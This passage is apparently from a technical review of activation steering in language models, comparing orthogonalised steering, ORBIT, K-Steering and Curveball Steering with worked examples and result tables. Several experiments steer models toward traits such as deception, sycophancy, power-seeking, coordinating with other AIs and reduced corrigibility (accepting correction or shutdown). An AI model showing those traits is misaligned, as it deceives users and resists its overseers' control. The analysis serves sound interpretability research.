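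This is 1 when α = 2, and 0 when α is at most 1 or at least 3. Four copies of it, each centred on a different strength, could trigger four different behaviours along the same direction.

With one more ReLU unit, adding both vectors could start a third behaviour that neither causes alone. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of v₁ and v₂, then relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) is 0 when the experimenter adds either vector alone in an amount of 1, and 0.5 when they add both in that amount. These ReLU units only illustrate how a network could produce such results, and Hewitt's models may do it in another way.

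Hewitt's vector makes the model perform different tasks at different strengths, so an experimenter must know the strength as well as the direction to predict which task it will perform. If the direction had one meaning, changing the strength would change only how much of that meaning the model expressed. Cosine similarity can't reveal the switch between tasks because it ignores length. A probe along the same direction wouldn't reveal it either, because its score would rise steadily with the strength while the model switched from one behaviour to another.

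### Would averages of natural activations do the same?

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. An optimiser can adjust thousands of entries to produce whatever outputs the experimenter wants, so it may find a vector unlike anything that occurs when the model reads ordinary text. In 2024, a researcher who writes as jacob g w reported that many different steering vectors in one model could trigger very similar behaviours, so optimisation has a lot of freedom in which vector it finds.

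Hewitt rejects this reply. Averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and vectors found by optimisation often steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt challenges anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

But a vector can steer well by using a route through the network that ordinary text never uses. There is also some evidence that vectors taken from a model's own activations behave more simply. Mueller and colleagues' features added up almost perfectly. Kocielnik and colleagues combined vectors for questionnaires and games, and usually got both intended effects. When Hu and colleagues steered too strongly, the text broke down into repetition, with no sign of a coherent new task, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the same. But none of these researchers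 searched for unrelated behaviours at every strength, so they could have missed some.

The distinction between natural and artificial vectors is also unclear in practice. A difference in means comes from real activations, but adding a large multiple of it can move the model's activations far outside their usual range. Shih and colleagues' vectors, for instance, had an effect only when they were far longer than the natural difference.

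Ordinary steering vectors also fail to match the autoencoder features for their concepts, so matching is not a clear test of whether a vector is natural. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The feature for the intended concept was among a vector's top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than expected by chance. Either these vectors don't represent their concepts in the way the hypothesis predicts, or the autoencoder is a poor standard for judging them.

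Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, at least in some contexts. The experiments show that a network can respond to the same direction in very different ways, but not how often this happens with differences in means. That is enough reason for experimenters to have to test the strength as well as the direction. *SteeringSafety* measured side effects at the strength that worked best for each vector, and the same vector could have different side effects at other strengths.

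## Alternatives to one fixed vector

One fixed vector can change behaviours it wasn't meant to change, and the best direction may differ between prompts. Some remedies keep the vector but change when or how researchers apply it. For example, they may steer only when a classifier triggers it or a condition is met, or they may average several probes. Other remedies alter the vector or replace it with an adjustment that depends on the current activation.

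### Warm but not sycophantic

A chatbot that supports people in distress should be warm without agreeing with everything they say. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat this way with two difference-in-means vectors, one for sycophancy and one for warmth. For the warmth vector, they had language models write five replies to each of 1,000 prompts, ranging from very cold to very warm but with the same facts and degree of agreement.

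They then measured how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer to one set of multiple-choice questions and the warm answer to another:

| Steering | Sycophantic answers (%) | Warm answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy vector subtracted | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth vector added | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, original vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised | 51.5 | 42.0 |
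| Both, orthogonalised, with levels set directly | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy by 39 points and warmth by 35, a selectivity of only 1.1. Adding the warmth vector raised warmth by 4.5 points, far too little to offset the loss. Orthogonalising the vectors recovered 12 or 13 points of warmth, but the model was still much less warm than before steering.

### Removing the shared part

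Suppose the sycophancy vector is s = (1, 0) and the warmth vector is w = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Orthogonalising w against s means subtracting the part of w that lies along s:

w′ = w − (w · s)s = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

The remaining vector has length 0.8, and adding it no longer moves the activation along s.

How much this weakens steering depends on how later layers compute warmth. If they use only the second entry, w′ works as well as w. If they use only the first, all of w's effect came from the shared part, so w′ has no effect at any strength. If they compute the dot product with w, adding w′ raises warmth by 0.64, compared with 1 for w.

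In that last case, orthogonalising can make it harder to raise warmth and lower sycophancy together. Let s′ be the sycophancy vector after removing its overlap with w, and suppose later layers measure each trait along its original vector:

| Vector added | Change in sycophancy | Change in warmth |
|---|---|---|
| w − s = (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| w′ − s = (−1, 0.8) | −1 | +0.04 |
| w − s′ = (−0.04, 1.28) | −0.04 | +1 |
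| (−1, 2) | −1 | +1 |

Orthogonalising the warmth vector gives the full drop in sycophancy but almost no extra warmth, while orthogonalising the sycophancy vector gives the full increase in warmth but almost no drop in sycophancy. The vector in the last row gives both full changes, but it is 2.24 units long, more than twice the length of s or w.

Ogasawara and colleagues mainly use a change of coordinates, which describes an activation by how much of s and how much of w it contains. Raising the amount of w by 1 in these coordinates adds w, the same as plain addition. The rise in warm answers from 30% to 42% must therefore come from something else, such as removing the overlap, which they describe in an appendix, or using different strengths.

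The coordinates do matter when researchers set a trait to a chosen level instead of adding a fixed amount. If an activation starts at (0, 0), setting its score along s to −1 moves it to (−1, 0). Setting its score along w to 1 then moves it to (−0.04, 1.28), which undoes almost all of the first change. The new coordinates let researchers set both levels together, so the order doesn't matter.

The researchers also tested five pairs of overlapping traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.87. They measured how far they could move one trait's score while pushing the other trait down or up:

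| Model and method | Other trait pushed down | Other trait pushed up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain addition | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, levels set directly | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Llama-2-7B, levels set after orthogonalising | 3.22 | 3.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain addition | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, levels set directly | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, levels set after orthogonalising | 0.69 | 0.38 |

In Llama, most of the improvement came from setting levels, not from orthogonalising. In Qwen, plain addition worked best when the other trait was pushed up. The Qwen rows cover three of the pairs.

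Orthogonalising can also hurt when the targets support one another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers steered towards unbiased, non-toxic and truthful answers. Setting levels directly gave scores of 72.0%, 96.0% and 84.0%, compared with 69.5%, 95.0% and 78.5% after orthogonalising. We would expect a small loss on all three if the shared part helped with each.

### Why geometry can't fill an empty region

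When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their training activations along the two vectors, almost none lay in the region for warm replies that are not sycophantic. But their dataset contained warm replies that disagreed with the user. For 503 prompts, the correct reply contradicted the user's belief, and a review by GPT-6 Astra found that no reply endorsed that belief at any level of warmth.

The activations for these replies were evidently not in the region that the two vectors define as warm disagreement. The model may represent warmth as partly sycophantic, or the sycophancy vector, which came from a separate dataset, may partly encode warmth.

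Orthogonalising can't determine where a model represents warm disagreement. Suppose the average activations are (0, 0) for cold disagreement, (2, 0) for cold sycophancy and (2, 2) for warm sycophancy. Adding the difference between warm and cold sycophancy to cold disagreement gives (0, 2), but the model might represent warm disagreement at (1, 3) or anywhere else. Its position can't be calculated from the other three averages, so researchers need examples of all four kinds of reply, labelled for both traits.

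### Rotating towards several targets

Steering towards several traits at once raises another problem, because their vectors can differ in length or partly cancel. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found that the longest trait vector at one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. At another layer, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45. Their method rotates the activation instead of just adding the vectors:

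1. For each trait, take the difference in means and the main direction in which the training pairs vary around it. Together, these directions span a subspace with at most two dimensions per trait.
2. Split the activation into a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part stays the same.
3. Score the activation along each trait's difference in means. A trait with a positive score gets a weight of zero, and one with a score of −3 gets a weight of 3.
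4. Add up the trait directions using these weights, and rotate the inside part to point along the sum without changing its length.

For example, suppose two traits have perpendicular directions and the inside part is (−3, −4), with length 5. The weights are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the rotated part is (3, 4). The trait that was further on the wrong side gets the larger weight. An optional last step adds each trait's difference in means, multiplied by its weight.

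ORBIT does not remove the overlap between traits, despite the word "orthogonal" in its full name. It also uses zero as the threshold for deciding which traits need correction, so it would never correct a trait if every activation scored positively along that trait's direction.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on five conversational tones and on five traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each reply showed the target tones or traits. The table gives the averages over all pairs of targets. K-Steering is a classifier-based method, described below.

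| Model and targets | No steering | Sum of mean differences | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |

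ORBIT clearly outperforms the plain sum for traits and slightly outperforms it for tones. But with three tones at once, the plain sum scored slightly higher in Qwen (5.62 against 5.59) and Llama-3.1-8B (5.74 against 5.65). In the table's settings, ORBIT lowered coherence by about 2 to 4 points out of 100, compared with 5 to 10 for the plain sum. Scores on six short tests of general ability mostly stayed within three points of the unsteered model's.

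However, rotation accounts for only part of the gain. For pairs of traits in Qwen, the score was 1.66 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the optional last step, which adds differences in means. More than half of the improvement therefore came from that step. ORBIT also intervenes twice in every layer, while the baseline adds its vectors at a single layer. A fairer control would add the weighted differences in means everywhere ORBIT intervenes, without rotation.

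One pair of targets was empathy and sycophancy. When the researchers combined separate rotations for the two traits, sycophancy stayed near 2 out of 10. ORBIT raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75, but it also raised sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44. A warm but candid chatbot needs high empathy with low sycophancy.

ORBIT can also raise one trait while lowering another. In Llama-3.2-3B, it raised casual tone from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered expert tone from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence fell from 94.7 to 84.4. But casual replies tend not to sound expert anyway, so these two traits are easier to separate than warmth and sycophancy.

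### Following a classifier's gradient

A fixed vector can't work when different activations need opposite pushes. In the earlier XOR example, the user is right when the two entries have the same sign, so a classifier could use the score x₁x₂. To raise this score fastest, one moves along its gradient, which is (x₂, x₁):

| Activation | Gradient | After one step | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
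| (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −1) | −2 | 1 |

The two pushes are exact opposites. Adding (−1, 2) to both activations would move the second to (−3, 3) and lower its score to −9. If the classifier were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so the method would reduce to adding a fixed vector.

K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*, follows the gradient of a small neural network trained to recognise several tones or styles from an activation. While the language model is writing, K-Steering repeats three steps:

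1. Run the classifier on the current activation.
2. Compute a loss that falls when the scores for wanted labels rise and the scores for unwanted labels fall.
3. Find the gradient of this loss with respect to the activation, and take a small step in the opposite direction.

K-Steering can steer toward several targets at once, and its direction can change with the context. Because all the labels share one classifier, combining them in a new way requires no retraining, but adding a new label does.

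Oozeer and colleagues tested it on conversational tones in three models and on debating styles in two of them. They measured success with another classifier, trained on the final layer, and compared K-Steering with the average of the difference-in-means vectors. These are the average increases in the probability of the target labels:

| Number of targets | Difference in means | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|
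| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

K-Steering scored higher in almost every case, but the difference in means did better for pairs of tones in Mistral-7B (0.12 against 0.09). The measure may be biased towards K-Steering, because the scoring classifier has the same design as the one used for steering. As a check, GPT-4o-mini rated the text itself in 15 cases where the two methods' classifier scores differed most. K-Steering had the higher classifier score in all 15 but the higher text rating in only 10, three of them by just 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

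K-Steering's advantage disappeared when the researchers steered every layer. They tested six pairs of debating styles, encouraging one style in each pair and discouraging the other. On a score that combines success, strength and coherence, K-Steering averaged 0.75 and the difference in means 0.78. When the researchers tried removing a single style or tone, K-Steering beat the difference in means for six of ten debating styles but for none of the six tones.

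Ghasemi and colleagues found that K-Steering hardly changed their models' behaviour. But this may not be a fair test, because their classifier had hidden layers half as wide as the original's and was trained for 5 epochs instead of 30.

The evidence on fluency is mixed. K-Steering left accuracy on 171 MMLU questions unchanged, whereas steering with the difference in means lowered it by up to 4.5 points. But Oozeer and colleagues had set each method's strength to the largest value they found that kept the text coherent. When they took several large steps, the text became incoherent.

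### Steering along a curve

A fixed vector sometimes fails because the activations lie along a curve. Suppose they all have the form (x, x²), and steering should raise x by 2. At (0, 0), the correct vector to add is (2, 4). Adding the same vector at (1, 1) gives (3, 5), which is off the curve. The correct vector there is (2, 8), which gives (3, 9).

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, look for such curves with kernel PCA. This method performs PCA on an expanded version of each activation that includes products of its entries, such as x₁² and x₁x₂. A straight line in the expanded space can be a curve in the original one. The kernel, a formula such as

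k(x, y) = (x · y + 1)²

gives the dot product of two expanded activations without computing all the products. To steer, the method:

1. converts the activation into 20 kernel PCA coordinates;
2. adds a fixed vector, the direction between the two class averages in those coordinates;
3. converts the result back, which is possible only approximately;
4. restores whatever part of the original activation the 20 coordinates couldn't represent.

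The steering vector is fixed in the new coordinates, but its direction and length can vary in the original space. Like K-Steering, this method can steer in different directions in different contexts, but the variation comes from the shape of the data instead of a classifier.

The researchers compared it with the difference in means in two small models. For the first four rows, the table gives the rise in the probability of the target answer to multiple-choice questions, in percentage points. For the others, it gives the rise in a judge model's rating of free text, out of 100:

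| Target | Phi-3.5-mini, difference in means | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, difference in means | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
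| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The difference in means did at least as well as Curveball in 6 of the 16 comparisons, including three of the four free-text traits in Llama. Curveball's largest lead, for corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) in Phi, is hard to interpret. The difference in means barely affected any multiple-choice behaviour in Phi but changed its free text a great deal, so it may have needed a different strength for the multiple-choice questions. The researchers report no fluency scores, so some of the gains could also have come with less readable text.

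They offer separate evidence that activations lie on curved surfaces. They trained neural networks to compress activations into a few coordinates, then divided the shortest distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates. The ratio was often far above 1. But the two distances are in different units. If one compressed unit corresponded to three activation units, the ratio would be 3 even on a flat surface.

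### Do the steering directions form clusters?

Raval and colleagues also tested whether different activations need different steering directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, they used K-means to group the activations for uncorrigible answers, then computed a separate difference in means for each group, using the matching corrigible answers. These vectors pointed well away from the overall difference in means and formed clusters of their own. When the researchers took small steps with Curveball and converted them back, the resulting directions also fell into separate groups.

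They conclude that a single vector is a compromise between several competing directions. However, the answer letters could produce the same pattern. The corrigible answer is A in some questions and B in others. Suppose corrigibility adds 1 to the first entry of the activation, and answering B instead of A adds 3 to the second:

| Uncorrigible answer | Corrigible answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
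| A | B | (1, 3) |
| B | A | (1, −3) |

K-means would probably group the uncorrigible answers by letter, giving two steering vectors that each have a cosine of only 0.32 with their average, (1, 0). The clusters would be real, but the average would be the better steering vector because the effects of the letters cancel out in it.

Two of the study's results fit this explanation. The clusters were generally clearer for the multiple-choice behaviours than for the free-text traits, which have no answer letters. For corrigibility in Llama, the main example of clustering, the difference in means worked slightly better than Curveball. Repeating the analysis on questions where the corrigible answer always has the same letter would show whether the clusters remain.

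### Costs and the missing prompting baseline

ORBIT needs about as much data as a difference in means. Ghasemi and colleagues used up to 150 pairs per target, and using only 10 for the second direction of each trait had little effect. K-Steering needs enough labelled activations to train a classifier, and Oozeer and colleagues built datasets of about 1,000 prompts each. Curveball used about 2,000 to 4,900 matched examples per target.

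All three methods take far more arithmetic than adding a vector, but little compared with running the model. Llama-3.2-3B performs roughly three billion multiplications per token. One step of K-Steering at one layer adds about two million, and so does ORBIT with two targets. Curveball compares every new activation with all the stored ones, so the arithmetic grows with the dataset. With 2,000 stored activations, it would add around 1% to the work of running the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. K-Steering takes much more computation with many steps at every layer, and finding a good strength for each combination of targets adds more.

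None of the four studies compares its method with asking the model for the desired behaviour. Prompting would have been an easy baseline for ORBIT and K-Steering, because the researchers already used such instructions to create their training examples. For instance, Ghasemi and colleagues collected examples of empathy by telling the model to acknowledge feelings and respond with compassion. Prompting can be hard to beat, as it was when Bas and Novak had a model imitate public figures.
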